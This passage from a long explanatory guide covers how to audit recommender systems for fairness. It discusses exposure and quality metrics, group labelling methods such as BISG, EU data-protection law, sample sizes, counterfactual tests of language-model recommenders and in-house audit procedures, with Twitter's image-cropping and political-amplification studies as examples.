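Some researchers collect cleaner data by showing users randomly chosen items. This removes the influence of the old ranking but not the recruiters' prejudice, because recruiters still make the choices. To correct for that prejudice, the auditor needs a measure of suitability from another source, such as assessors who judge qualifications without knowing the candidate's group. Without one, the auditor should report exposure both with and without the adjustment for relevance. The true figure may lie between the two, or outside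 that range if the exposure estimates are also wrong.

### Comparing pairs

Another approach is to take one candidate from each group and check who ranks higher. The four candidates from A and four from B form 16 pairs, and B's candidate ranks higher in only one. This win rate of 1 in 16 doesn't by itself show unfairness, because it doesn't account for the candidates' suitability.

Auditors can instead count how often the more relevant candidate of a pair comes first. They do this separately for pairs in which A's candidate is more relevant and pairs in which B's is:

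pairwise accuracy for B = pairs with B more relevant and ranked higher ÷ pairs with B more relevant

The site gets all 15 pairs right for A and the only pair right for B, so the ratio is 1.00 and B passes. This metric suits a complaint that the system makes more mistakes about one group than another. It does not need a discount, and adding 1 to every relevance score would not change it.

The same properties limit what the measure can detect. Moving a candidate from second place to first counts the same as moving one from eighth to seventh, if each overtakes one candidate from the other group. Any prejudice in the relevance scores carries over into the result, because those scores determine which order is correct. In this example, B's perfect score is based on only one pair.

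### Inequality across all providers

An auditor who has no group labels, or who is worried about a few providers taking nearly all the attention, can measure inequality across everyone. The usual metric is the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes:

G = sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all ordered pairs ÷ (2n² × average of x)

Here x is each provider's exposure and n is the number of providers. G is 0 if all providers get the same exposure and approaches 1 if one provider gets all of it. For the eight candidates, G is 0.21.

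The Gini coefficient would still be 0.21 if the site moved all of group B to the top, because the same eight amounts of exposure would go to different people. It therefore cannot detect discrimination between groups. It also counts any inequality as unfair, even when it arises because recruiters find some candidates more suitable.

G depends heavily on which candidates are counted. If the site has 100 candidates and shows eight, including the other 92, who get zero exposure, raises G to 0.94. Every possible list of eight would score 0.94, so G can't be used to judge how the site chose them. Adding up exposure over many recruiters' lists helps, but if those lists together still have fewer places than there are candidates, even the fairest system cannot reach zero.

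In her University of Copenhagen doctoral thesis, *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, Rampisela (2026) found this flaw in several metrics. She corrects it by calculating the fairest and least fair results the system could achieve and rescaling the metric so that they score 0 and 1. Without that correction, two services with different numbers of items and places are hard to compare.

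### Quality of recommendations for users

Metrics for users usually compare how good their recommendations are. NDCG, a common quality score, uses the same discount as exposure. It adds up the weights of the positions that hold suitable items, then divides that sum by what it would be if those items were all at the top of the list.

Suppose a recruiter at a large firm finds the candidates in places 1 and 2 suitable, while a recruiter at a small firm finds those in places 6 and 8 suitable. The large firm's recruiter gets a perfect score of 1.00. The small firm's recruiter gets (0.356 + 0.315) ÷ (1 + 0.631) = 0.41. An auditor would calculate this score for every recruiter, average the scores within each group and report the difference or the ratio.

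The score depends on knowing what each user finds suitable. Researchers usually treat an item as unsuitable if the user has never rated or clicked on it. Rampisela points out that this underestimates the quality of the recommendations. A group that rates and clicks on fewer items may therefore seem to get worse recommendations than it does.

Closing the gap can also do harm. Some users have unusual tastes or want things the service barely stocks, so they cannot be as satisfied as others. Making everyone equally satisfied then requires giving the best-served users worse recommendations. Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2022) simulated this in *Online Certification of Preference-Based Fairness for Personalized Recommender Systems*, using listening histories from Last.fm and film ratings from MovieLens. A penalty for unequal satisfaction reduced total satisfaction by 10 percent for music and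 5 percent for films.

### Envy-freeness

Do and colleagues propose a different test. A recommender is envy-free if no user would prefer the recommendations that someone else gets:

u_m(π_n) ≤ u_m(π_m) + ε, for every pair of users m and n

Here π_m is the system's way of choosing recommendations for user m, and u_m measures how much user m likes the results, for example by the share m clicks on. The small tolerance ε keeps trivial differences from counting. The system can show men and women different jobs and still pass, provided each person prefers what they get to what others get. The auditor doesn't have to compare one person's satisfaction with another's, which is hard because people use scales differently.

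Past data cannot settle whether a user would have liked someone else's recommendations, so the auditor has to try them out. On a service with a million users, comparing everyone with everyone would take a trillion comparisons. Do and colleagues relax the standard. Most users must prefer their own recommendations to most of the alternatives, and a random sample is enough to check that:

users to test = ln(3 ÷ δ) ÷ λ, rounded up

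alternatives for each = ln(3 × users tested ÷ δ) ÷ ln(1 ÷ (1 − γ)), rounded up

In these formulas, δ is the accepted risk of an error, λ is the accepted share of envious users, and γ is the share of other people's recommendations that a user may prefer before counting as envious. With δ at 0.05 and both λ and γ at 0.1, the auditor tests 41 users and compares each with 75 others, however large the service is.

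At each step, the auditor shows a test user either their normal recommendation or the recommendation one of the 75 other users would have received in the same situation. The user's response narrows the plausible range for how good that alternative is. The auditor drops an alternative once it is clear that it beats the user's own recommendations by no more than the tolerance. If an alternative is clearly better than the user's own recommendations, the system fails. If the auditor has dropped every alternative for all 41 users, the system passes. To protect the test users, the auditor returns to their normal recommendations whenever their average satisfaction risks falling below a set fraction of its usual level.

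So far Do and colleagues have tested this method only on simulated users. It assumes that tastes and the recommender stay the same throughout the audit, and it needs access that only the company can grant. Showing one person another person's recommendations can also expose private information.

Envy-freeness also has a large gap as a standard, because a recommender can meet it while giving poor recommendations. The two recruiters in the example see the same eight candidates, so neither has reason to envy the other, even though one scores 1.00 for quality and the other 0.41. In the simulations, envy disappeared when Do and colleagues made the recommender so crude that it offered everyone the same popular items. If the auditor measures preference by clicks, a woman who has learned not to expect well-paid jobs may also seem content with what she gets.

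### Why metrics conflict

Metrics conflict because they reflect different ideas of what people deserve. If group B has lower average relevance than group A, the two groups cannot have both equal exposure and equal exposure per unit of relevance. Giving them equal exposure would raise B's exposure per unit of relevance to 0.8 ÷ 0.6 = 1.33, and A could then object that it gets less exposure than B relative to its relevance.

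Allowing a tolerance can make it possible to satisfy both measures. Suppose the site swapped the candidates in places 1 and 4 in 57 percent of viewings. B's ratio would be 0.80 by exposure and 1.07 by exposure per unit of relevance, so neither group would fall below four-fifths of the other. However, the list's relevance to recruiters, weighted by exposure, would drop by 2.7 percent. In the changed lists, three of the 15 pairs in which A's candidate is more relevant would also be in the wrong order, so the pairwise metric would show more mistakes against A.

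Fairness to providers can also conflict with fairness to users. Do and colleagues show that exposure in proportion to relevance can create envy among users. A recruiter who prefers candidates from A but also likes some from B will see a mixture, and may envy a colleague who likes only A's candidates and therefore sees more of them.

It is better to name one main metric that fits the complaint and publish the others beside it than to average them all into one fairness score. Bauer and colleagues include a warning from Jürgen Ziegler of the University of Duisburg-Essen that deriving an overall score from different measures is among the hardest problems in evaluating recommenders. Whoever set the weights would also be deciding whose claim matters more, and readers would see only the total.

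### People hidden by averages

Comparing group averages can hide a larger gap for people who belong to two disadvantaged groups. Suppose a job site has equal numbers of younger men, older men, younger women and older women. Recruiters view the average profile 100 times a month in every group except older women, who get 65 views. Women and older people each average 82.5 views, while men and younger people each average 100. Both comparisons pass the four-fifths rule with a ratio of 0.83, but the ratio of older women to each of the other three groups is 0.65, which fails it.

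Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025), in *Stairway to Fairness*, looked for this pattern in data on films, jobs and music. They asked four language models to recommend items to real users and measured how unequal the quality of the recommendations was between groups. The inequality grew as they combined more characteristics, such as sex, age and country, to define the groups. Part of that growth may be chance, because some combined groups contained only one or two users, and results for small groups vary more.

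They also found large differences between individuals within the groups. In one test on the film data, the Gini coefficient for recommendation quality was 0.13 between groups defined by sex, age and occupation, but 0.71 between individual users. The system could give the groups recommendations of almost equal quality while giving some people in each group very poor ones.

However, an auditor cannot just replace group metrics with individual ones. In these experiments, no individual metric consistently ranked the models in the same order as any group metric. Differences between individuals are also not always unfair, since some people's tastes are harder to predict. Rampisela argues in her thesis that individual fairness should mean similar treatment for similar people, whereas most of the metrics compare everyone with everyone. Her alternative gives more weight to gaps between more similar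 users, but someone still has to define similarity.

### Critical tests of the metrics

Researchers proposed many of these formulas without checking how they behave. Rampisela's thesis examines more than 29 of them, mainly those for individual items and users. Some are undefined in ordinary cases because they require dividing by zero. Others give nearly the same score to very different systems.

The metrics that combine exposure and relevance for individual items did particularly badly in the 2024 tests by Rampisela and colleagues. They ran four recommenders, each with and without a step to spread exposure more evenly, on data about music, beauty products, videos and films. On the film data, three metrics for which 0 is perfectly fair gave very different scores for the same recommendations. The share of items doing worse than they would in a random order was above 0.9, a measure of the distance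 between clicks and relevance was about 0.25, and a measure of the gap between actual and deserved exposure was almost exactly 0.

They then built a deliberately bad recommender for 1,000 artificial users. It showed every user the same ten items out of 10,000, and those items were relevant to almost none of them. Five of the metrics still scored it below 0.0015, close to perfect fairness, so a company could mislead readers by publishing an accurate score.

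Rampisela and colleagues advise measuring fairness and relevance separately. They did not test ratios between groups, such as the 0.76 in the job-site example, so their results do not discredit that figure. Most of this criticism comes from one research group working with stored data, and other teams should repeat the tests on live services. Meanwhile, an auditor can check a metric by using it to score one obviously fair list and one obviously unfair list. If the scores barely differ, the auditor should choose another metric.

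### Setting a threshold and defending it

The four-fifths rule is a weak default for exposure. The agencies wrote it for selection rates in hiring, and there is no particular reason a gap in attention should start to matter at 80 percent. Even in hiring, the result depends on whether the auditor counts acceptances or rejections. If an employer accepts 90 percent of group A and 75 percent of group B, the ratio is 0.83, which passes, even though the employer rejects group B's candidates 2.5 times as often.

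Before choosing a threshold, the auditor should work out which values the metric can take. With four candidates from each group in eight places, B's exposure ratio cannot fall below 0.54, even if B gets the bottom four places. A pass mark of 0.5 would approve every possible list, including the actual one, whose ratio of 0.57 is close to the worst possible. In *The Quest for Reliable Metrics of Responsible AI*, Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025) similarly warn that if 0 means fair, a score of 0.5 looks moderate on a scale from 0 to 1 but is poor if the system can only score between 0.3 and 0.6.

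The threshold should depend on how much harm the gap causes. Suppose each candidate in group A gets 200 profile views a month, each candidate in group B gets 160, and one view in 50 leads to an interview. The ratio is 0.8, and each candidate in group B loses almost one interview a month. That is a serious loss on a job site, whereas 40 fewer plays a month on a music service might matter very little to an artist. The same ratio can therefore justify different thresholds. Readers can also dispute an estimate of harm more easily than a bare percentage.

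The auditor should also ask how small the company could reasonably make the gap. If reordering some lists would close most of the gap and make the results 2.7 percent less relevant to recruiters, the company will struggle to defend a threshold that permits the whole gap. The answer also affects whether a European company can justify indirect discrimination.

A system that produces millions of lists may need a two-part threshold. For Meta's housing adverts, "variance" is how far an advert's audience departs from the comparison group, and "coverage" is the share of adverts whose variance stays within a given limit. Without the coverage requirement, a few badly skewed adverts could go unnoticed if the average were good.

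Small changes can reverse the verdict when the ratio is close to the threshold. If the job site swapped the candidates in places 3 and 4, whose relevance is 0.75 and 0.70, B's exposure per unit of relevance would rise from 0.76 to 0.82 of A's, and B would pass even though the other six candidates had not moved. The auditor should therefore publish the ratio itself, its margin of error and the result under other plausible discounts. If these fall on both sides of the threshold, the auditor should report that the audit is inconclusive.

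## Finding out who belongs to which group, and whether a gap is real

The job site's eight candidates were labelled A or B, but real users rarely are. Many services know a user's age and sex, but few record ethnicity, religion or disability. The dating app Breeze, for example, was still looking for a lawful way to measure its suspected bias in 2024. An auditor without group labels has to obtain them, then work out whether chance or labelling mistakes could have produced the gap.

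### Asking people

The simplest way to find out who belongs to a group is to ask people. For ethnicity or religion, a person's own answer is usually the best evidence, but the people who answer may differ from those who don't. Suppose half of a group's members use the job site often and see 50 suitable vacancies a month, while the other half use it rarely and see 30. The group's true average is 40. If 40 percent of the frequent users answer but only 10 percent of the others do, the average among those who answer is 46, so the group's shortfall looks much smaller than it is. Since the company knows how active everyone is, the auditor can correct this by counting each infrequent user's answer four times.

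An audit needs group averages rather than a label for every user, so a survey of a random sample is enough. It is also better than a banner inviting everyone to fill in a form, because the banner mostly reaches people who are easy to reach. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) points out that the EU's rules for DSA audits require auditors to justify both the sample size and how they drew the sample.

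People may answer more freely if the company never sees their answers. A university or survey firm can collect the answers under random code numbers, and the company can send this third party the outcomes under the same codes. The third party then returns only the average for each group. It should withhold results for very small groups, because an average over three people can reveal a lot about each of them.

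The way an audit assigns people to groups also has to fit the complaint. A recruiter who discriminates reacts to the ethnicity that a name or photo suggests, which may not be how the candidate identifies. To study recruiters' prejudice, an auditor might ask several assessors how they perceive each profile. The written scope should specify whether the audit uses self-identified or perceived labels.

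### Guessing from surname and address

When asking is impractical, auditors in the United States often use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), as Meta does in a modified form for its housing adverts. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed it to study gaps in health care. It combines two sets of census figures:

P(group | surname, area) = P(group | surname) × P(area | group) ÷ the sum of this product over all groups

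In an invented example, 50 percent of people nationally with a certain surname are white, 40 percent are Black and 10 percent belong to other groups. A person with that surname lives in a neighbourhood that is home to 2 of every 100,000 white people in the country, 10 of every 100,000 Black people and 4 of every 100,000 others. Multiplying each surname share by the matching neighbourhood figure gives 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 for white, 0.4 × 10 = 4.0 for Black and 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 for the rest. Dividing each by their total, 5.4, gives probabilities of 19, 74 and 7 percent. White was the most likely group based on the surname alone, but Black is the most likely once the address is included.

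The formula assumes that, within an ethnic group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live. That assumption fails if, say, recent immigrants have distinctive names and settle in particular districts. Many Black and white Americans also share surnames, so their estimates depend mostly on address, and the method makes more mistakes in mixed neighbourhoods. The method also needs tables of ethnicity by surname and by area. The US Census Bureau publishes these, but many European countries have nothing comparable.

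### What wrong labels do to a gap

Suppose groups A and B are the same size and have success rates of 50 and 40 percent. If 80 percent of the labels in each group are right and the mistakes are unrelated to the outcome, the people labelled A are 80 percent A and 20 percent B, so their success rate is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 40 = 48 percent. The rate for people labelled B is 42 percent. The measured gap is therefore 6 points, while the true gap is 10.

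The loss is greater when one group is small. If B makes up 10 percent of users and the labels are just as accurate, fewer than a third of the people labelled B belong to B, and the measured gap falls to 2.8 points.

If the auditor knows how often the labels are wrong, they can calculate the true gap from the measured one. With two equal groups and 80 percent accuracy, dividing the measured gap of 6 by 0.6 gives the true gap of 10. Some surveys introduce errors on purpose to protect respondents. For example, an app could send the person's true answer 60 percent of the time and a randomly chosen group the other 40 percent. With two groups, 80 percent of the labels would be right, but nobody could be sure which group any one person belongs to.

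Mistakes related to the outcome can have the opposite effect. Suppose half of group B lives in mostly-B districts and has a success rate of 35 percent, while the other half lives elsewhere and has a rate of 45 percent. A method based on addresses might label only the first half as B. The gap would then appear to be 13 points when it is really 10.

BISG produces probabilities, and how the auditor uses them matters as much as their accuracy. Suppose half the users have an 80 percent chance of belonging to A and a success rate of 48 percent, while the other half have a 20 percent chance and a rate of 42 percent. There are three obvious calculations:

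| Method | Estimated gap |
|---|---|
| Put everyone in their likelier group | 6 points |
| Count each person partly in both groups, in proportion to the probabilities | 3.6 points |
| Calculate how much success rises as the probability of being in A goes from 0 to 100 percent | 10 points |

The third method is right if the site treats people according to their group, wherever they live. But a site that ignores group and favours some districts over others could produce the same figures, in which case the true gap is 3.6 points and the second method is right. An auditor who relies on inferred labels can't tell from the data which is happening, so they should publish both estimates and ask a few thousand people for their ethnicity to see which is closer.

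### What EU law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans processing "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. These categories include ethnicity, religion, political opinions, trade union membership, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on the list, so comparing women with men is legally much easier than comparing ethnic groups.

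Guessing a user's sensitive traits does not get around the ban. In draft guidelines, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2025), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, stated that the special categories can include inferred data, even when the inference is wrong. It relied on a 2023 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice in a case about Meta. Guessing a user's ethnicity from their surname would therefore need an exception too.

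This creates a conflict with equality law, which holds a company responsible for indirect discrimination it may be unable to detect without such data. The AI Act of 2024 resolved the conflict only for providers of high-risk systems, a class that includes many recruitment tools. They could process sensitive data to detect and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved that exception into a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to the providers and users of other AI systems. According to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, the change took effect on 27 July 2026. A dating app in Breeze's position now has a clearer legal route to an audit, though a narrow one:

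| Condition in Article 4a | Likely effect on a fairness audit |
|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective | The company must explain why less sensitive data would miss the gap |
| Technical limits on re-use, strong security and pseudonymisation | The labels must stay out of the ranking model |
| Access only for authorised people, with records of who had it | The audit team needs a separate store for the labels |
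| No transfer to other parties and no access by them | Hired auditors and outside researchers may be unable to see the labels |
| Deletion once the company has corrected the bias or the retention period ends | The next audit may need new labels |
| A written explanation of why the processing was strictly necessary | The written scope can supply much of it |

The ban on access by other parties could prevent a university or survey firm from holding the labels. Article 4a does not define "other parties", so it is unclear whether the term covers a contractor working under the company's instructions. A survey firm that got each participant's explicit consent would rely on a different exception and might avoid the ban.

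For systems that are not high-risk, the bias must also be likely to harm health or safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. A job site or dating app can show this more easily than a music service checking whether its playlists suit one ethnic group better than another. In January 2026, privacy regulators recommended that processing under this exception remain strictly necessary and subject to robust safeguards, the National Law Review reported.

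Article 4a permits testing but expressly does not require it for systems outside the high-risk class. Recruitment systems will have to meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements, which include checking for bias, but the start date has moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

The largest platforms must also assess discrimination risks under the DSA. In its 2025 draft guidelines, the EDPB told them to take measures against discriminatory bias where their assessment called for it, and recommended safeguards such as pseudonymisation. The draft gave no separate permission to collect sensitive data to find that bias. The EDPB says in both the draft and the final version, *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), that a platform that identifies systemic risks will probably have to carry out a data protection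 impact assessment, a formal study of the risks its data processing creates. A platform that wants to test for ethnic bias should expect to need Article 4a or one of the GDPR's own exceptions.

Even data that looks harmless can be restricted. The DSA requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that is not based on profiling. In its report on the consultation, the EDPB (2026) said that platforms should process a user's choice of feed only to comply with the DSA, unless they have another legal basis. An auditor who wants to test whether one group gets worse results because more of its members choose the unprofiled feed should first check whether the platform has such a basis. In its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the EDPB promised joint guidelines with the European Commission on the AI Act and data protection law during 2026. Those guidelines would be a natural place to settle who counts as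 another party.

### How many people a test needs

Suppose 5.0 percent of applicants in group A get an interview and 4.5 percent of those in group B. B's applicants get a tenth fewer interviews, which could matter a great deal across a country's labour market. Detecting such a gap takes a large sample:

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at the usual 5 percent. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting the gap if it is real, at 80 percent. The required sample size is about 28,400 people in each group.

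The size of the gap matters most, because the formula divides by its square. Telling 50 percent from 45 percent takes about 1,560 people per group, while telling 5.0 percent from 4.75 percent takes about 116,000. Wrong labels increase the number of people needed because they shrink the measured gap. If 80 percent of the labels are right, the 28,400 rises to about 79,000.

Extra data on the majority group, A, cannot make up for having too few people from the minority group, B. If A has ten times as many members as B, the test still needs about 15,000 people from B, and it would need about 13,500 even with unlimited data on A.

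The formula also assumes that the observations are independent. A log of 50,000 profile views may come from only 1,000 recruiters, each with their own habits. If the correlation between two views by the same recruiter is 0.1, those 50,000 views carry about as much information as 8,500 independent ones. An auditor who ignores this will report a margin of error that is far too small.

A confidence interval gives more information than a verdict of significant or not significant. With 28,400 people per group and measured rates of 5.0 percent for A and 4.5 percent for B, the 95 percent interval for the gap runs from about 0.15 to 0.85 points. With 2,000 per group and the same rates, it runs from 0.8 points in B's favour to 1.8 points in A's. A company could truthfully announce that the smaller audit found no statistically significant gap, but that audit would not have ruled out a failure of the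 four-fifths rule, because the interval for the ratio of B's rate to A's would run from 0.68 to 1.19. To support a finding that a system passes, the whole interval should lie on the acceptable side of the threshold.

A gap too large to be chance can still have an acceptable explanation, such as a qualification that the scope allows. Ferrara presents a test called CONDOR for auditors who can see the candidates' features and the final ranking but not the model. It removes what the accepted features predict about candidates' ranks and groups, then checks whether what remains of the two is still related. If it is, candidates with the same recorded qualifications rank higher or lower depending on their group. The test can only account for qualifications in the data.

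### Small groups and deliberate noise

Dividing users by several characteristics at once quickly produces tiny groups. If every applicant has a 10 percent chance of an interview, a group of 20 will get no interviews 12 percent of the time. An auditor who checks 50 such groups should expect about six of them to have no interviews by chance.

Ferrara suggests choosing the method by group size. For large groups, an auditor can use a Wald test, which divides the gap by its standard error. For small ones, Ferrara uses Bayesian inference, which starts with a range of plausible rates and narrows it as data come in. For example, an auditor might first treat every rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. After seeing 20 applicants and no interviews, the auditor could be 95 percent sure that the group's rate was below about 13 percent, which would not show that the rate was lower than another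 group's 10 percent.

Ferrara's framework also identifies a "no-power zone", where a group has too few members for the test to detect a given gap. An auditor should publish the smallest gap the test could detect for each group. "We could have detected a gap of 20 points or more" is much more informative than "we found no gap". If a group in this zone matters, the auditor can combine several months of data, survey more of its members or interview them about what they see.

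Privacy protection makes the problem worse for small groups. In differential privacy, the company adds random noise to published counts so that readers can learn almost nothing about whether any one person is in the data. A lower value of the parameter ε means stronger protection and more noise. When ε is 0.1, the noise added to a simple count has a standard deviation of about 14. Noise of that size changes the success rate by about 0.03 percentage points in a group of 50,000 applicants, but by 28 points in a group of 50, which is more than almost any gap the auditor might be looking for. The company should disclose how much noise it added so that the auditor can include it in the margin of error.

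### Stored logs and live tests

Most audits start with stored logs because they are cheap and cover millions of people. But a log records reactions only to what the system displayed. If a job site has rarely shown women engineering vacancies, its logs contain little evidence of whether women would have applied. A new ranking that shows women more of these jobs may score worse on the old data, because every vacancy they never saw counts as one they did not want.

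Moderation creates a similar blind spot. Sekwenz and colleagues distinguish samples drawn before a platform moderates content from samples drawn afterwards, which leave out whatever the platform removed. An auditor who samples only visible posts could conclude that two groups' posts get equal exposure, even if the platform wrongly deletes one group's posts more often.

If the old system chose items partly at random and recorded the probabilities, the auditor can correct for its choices. For example, a click on a vacancy that had a 10 percent chance of appearing counts ten times, to make up for the nine times in ten that the site showed something else. The results are unstable when the probabilities are very small, and the method cannot help with vacancies the site never showed.

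A cleaner solution is to show some users randomly chosen items. Petrov notes that researchers often use data collected this way to test methods for removing statistical bias, but rarely to test methods for making recommenders fairer. In Petrov's experiments, some fairness methods did better on randomly collected data and others did not, so a company that picks a fairness method using its ordinary logs may pick the wrong one.

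The company can measure the effect of a change to the system in a live test by randomly assigning users to the old or new ranking and comparing the gap between groups under each. This needs even more people, because the result is a difference between two gaps. With success rates near 5 percent, detecting that a new ranking has closed a half-percentage-point gap takes about 57,000 people from each of the two groups under each ranking, or 227,000 altogether.

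Live tests can mislead when the people being ranked compete with each other. If the new ranking moves women in the test group up recruiters' lists, it pushes other candidates down, including those in the control group, so the comparison exaggerates the benefit. Assigning whole cities or job categories to one ranking or the other reduces this problem but leaves far fewer independent units to compare.

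A live test also exposes people to a ranking that may treat them worse, so the company should decide beforehand how large a loss would end the test. The company can randomly assign which ranking people see, but not their sex or ethnicity.

### Changing one detail for a language model

An auditor can come close to doing that with a recommender built on a language model, which takes a description of the user in ordinary language and writes a list of suggestions. The auditor writes a profile of an invented job-seeker, makes copies that differ only in the stated sex or ethnicity, and compares the resulting lists. Because the people are invented, the test doesn't require anyone's sensitive data.

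Language models often give different answers to the same question, so the auditor must first measure that variation. Suppose two runs of an identical profile produce lists of ten jobs with eight in common. The two lists contain 12 different jobs in total, so the overlap is 8 out of 12, or 0.67. If the lists for a man and a woman share only six jobs, the overlap is 6 out of 14, or 0.43. Only the drop from 0.67 to 0.43 could be due to the change of sex. The auditor should repeat the comparison over many profiles and several wordings, because even thousands of runs of one profile reveal little about the system as a whole.

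Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2023) used an early version of this test in *Is ChatGPT Fair for Recommendation?* They asked ChatGPT for music and films, first without describing the user and then with details such as sex, race or religion. They measured how closely each group's lists matched those from the neutral request and found a closer match for some groups than others. Their method treats the neutral list as the ideal, which is questionable. If that list is tailored to young American men, a list close to it may suit everyone else poorly.

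Deldjoo and Di Noia (2025) address this in *CFaiRLLM* by also checking the recommendations against what real users had liked, using film data from MovieLens and music data from Last.fm. They found larger gaps when they combined characteristics, particularly for music. Checking against users' likes measures harm better, because a changed list can be just as good as the original. But it requires real users' histories, which brings back the problems of stored logs.

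For jobs, the direction of the change matters more than the overlap. In *Who Gets the Callback?*, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) gave several open-weight language models 332,044 real job adverts and asked whether to interview a man or an equally qualified woman. Most of the models favoured men, especially for better-paid jobs. The share of interviews going to women ranged from about 1 percent with one model to about 87 percent with another, so a result for one model is weak evidence about others. Forcing a model to choose between two equal candidates can also turn a slight preference into a large gap in the totals, so a recommender that could list both might show a much smaller gap.

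A model can also pass such a test and still discriminate, because real users seldom state their sex or ethnicity, and the model may respond instead to clues such as a first name, a women's college or a career break. Auditors can easily swap first names, but changing a college or work history may also change the person's qualifications. To find out whether these clues affect real people, the auditor has to go back to real users and the labels they provide.

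## Audits run by the company that builds the system

The company that runs a recommender has its users' records, the code and the trained models, and it can change them, so its staff can answer questions that outsiders cannot. For example, an engineer at X could score the same posts with and without the blue checkmark. Bekavac and Mayer could not make that comparison because they did not have the scoring model.

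Staff can also compare the current ranking with versions the company tried and dropped, which may show whether a less harmful one was available. They can run live tests on users. Most importantly, they can audit a system before anyone uses it and stop the launch. Raji, Smart and colleagues point out in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) that outside audits tend to come after a system has harmed people. Eight of the paper's nine authors worked at Google, so they had an interest in the case for in-house audits, but they also knew how such companies work.

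### The SMACTR procedure

Raji and colleagues propose a procedure called SMACTR, which stands for scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. They borrowed much of it from aviation, medical devices and finance, where auditors expect written records.

In the scoping stage, the product team gives the auditors a requirements document explaining what the model is for and a statement of the principles it should meet. The auditors write an ethical review of the intended use and a social impact assessment, which covers who could be harmed and how badly. Raji and colleagues want the review to include independent experts and people from marginalised groups, because developers may not notice their own assumptions.

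In the mapping stage, the auditors record who built each part of the system and how the parts fit together. They interview the engineers and write up what they learn, including the reasons for decisions that no metric captures, such as the decision to train the model on recruiters' clicks instead of on who got hired. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a list of the ways a product could fail and the consequences of each failure. One entry might be that the model ranks people lower after a career break, which would mostly affect women.

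For artifact collection, the auditors use a checklist to make sure the documents they need exist. These include a datasheet, which describes where the training data came from, and a model card, which gives the model's intended use and its performance for different groups. The product team should write both during development, but documents are often scattered or missing, and the auditors may have to write them.

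In the testing stage, the auditors try to make the model fail, starting with the most serious risks on their list. For the job recommendation site, they might submit pairs of profiles that are identical except that one includes a career break. They produce a set of test results and a chart that rates each risk as high, medium or low, according to its likelihood and severity.

In the reflection stage, the auditors compare the results with the principles from the first stage and update the risk analysis. They agree on a plan with the engineers to fix the problems. All the paperwork goes into a design history file, which the auditors condense into a summary report. Management can then launch the model, change it or abandon it.

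Raji and colleagues illustrate the procedure with two invented projects, a photo booth that detects smiles and a tool that screens for child abuse, so they do not show that the procedure finds more faults than ordinary testing. They also do not specify how similar the results for different groups must be, so a company could complete every document and still approve a model with a large gap between groups. They acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the company they audit, and that an audit can become a way to manage the company's reputation.

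### Shared blind spots

People who overlooked a problem when they designed a system may overlook it again when they test it. Twitter's image-cropping tool is a well-documented example, although it was not a recommender. From 2018 the tool chose which part of a photo to show in a preview. It scored each point in the photo by how likely people were to look there first, then centred the crop on the highest-scoring point.

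In September 2020, Twitter users posted examples in which the site's image preview showed a white person and cut out a Black person. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) reports that some users had already raised a concern about gender in January 2019, but it attracted less attention. Twitter disclosed in *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) that it had tested the tool for bias before launch and found none. For each pair of groups, such as white and Black people, it had run 200 trials that each combined a face from each group in one image, and counted how often the tool selected each group's face.

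In *Image Cropping on Twitter*, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021) repeated the test inside the company with 10,000 pairs per comparison. An unbiased tool would select each group 50 percent of the time. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) reported that the tool selected women over men 58 percent of the time and white people over Black people 54 percent of the time. The original test, with 200 trials, was too small to detect a 54 percent preference reliably. Its margin of error was about 7 points either way, and a preference of that size would be statistically significant only about one time in five.

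The larger test had a margin of error of 1 point, but its 10,000 pairs reused photos of the same celebrities, including only 213 white women, so the margin applies to those photos and not to people in general. When the model scored men's photos separately instead of side by side, it favoured Black men over white men. The researchers suspected that contrast with the background contributed.

Yee and colleagues had tested for the problems that users complained about. In the summer of 2021, Twitter ran a modest prize contest for outsiders to find others. According to Platformer's *How Twitter got research right*, the winners found that the tool favoured slim, young faces and English over Arabic script, and disadvantaged people with white or grey hair. Two rounds of internal testing had not covered these kinds of bias.

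The in-house researchers had an advantage in finding a remedy. They concluded that equal rates would not solve the problem, because people should decide how their own photos appear. Twitter began showing photos of standard proportions in full on its phone apps. An audit limited to the metric might have led the company to adjust the model and keep using it.

### Choosing a metric the system can pass

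Staff who know how their system behaves can choose a metric that makes it look good, perhaps without meaning to. Twitter's study of political tweets shows how much depends on this choice. When the company introduced its ranked feed in 2016, it kept a random 1 percent of users worldwide on a chronological feed. Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared this group, which included nearly two million daily active accounts, with a sample of users who had the ranked feed. No outsider could have set up such an experiment. They measured amplification like this:

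amplification = (share of ranked-feed users who saw the tweets ÷ share of chronological-feed users who saw them) − 1

The tweets came from 3,634 accounts of legislators in the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Spain and Japan, between April and August 2020. In every country except Germany, the ranked feed amplified the main right-wing party significantly more than the main left-wing one. The gap was widest in Canada, where the feed amplified the Conservatives by 167 percent and the Liberals by 43 percent. In Britain, it amplified the Conservatives by 176 percent and Labour by 112 percent.

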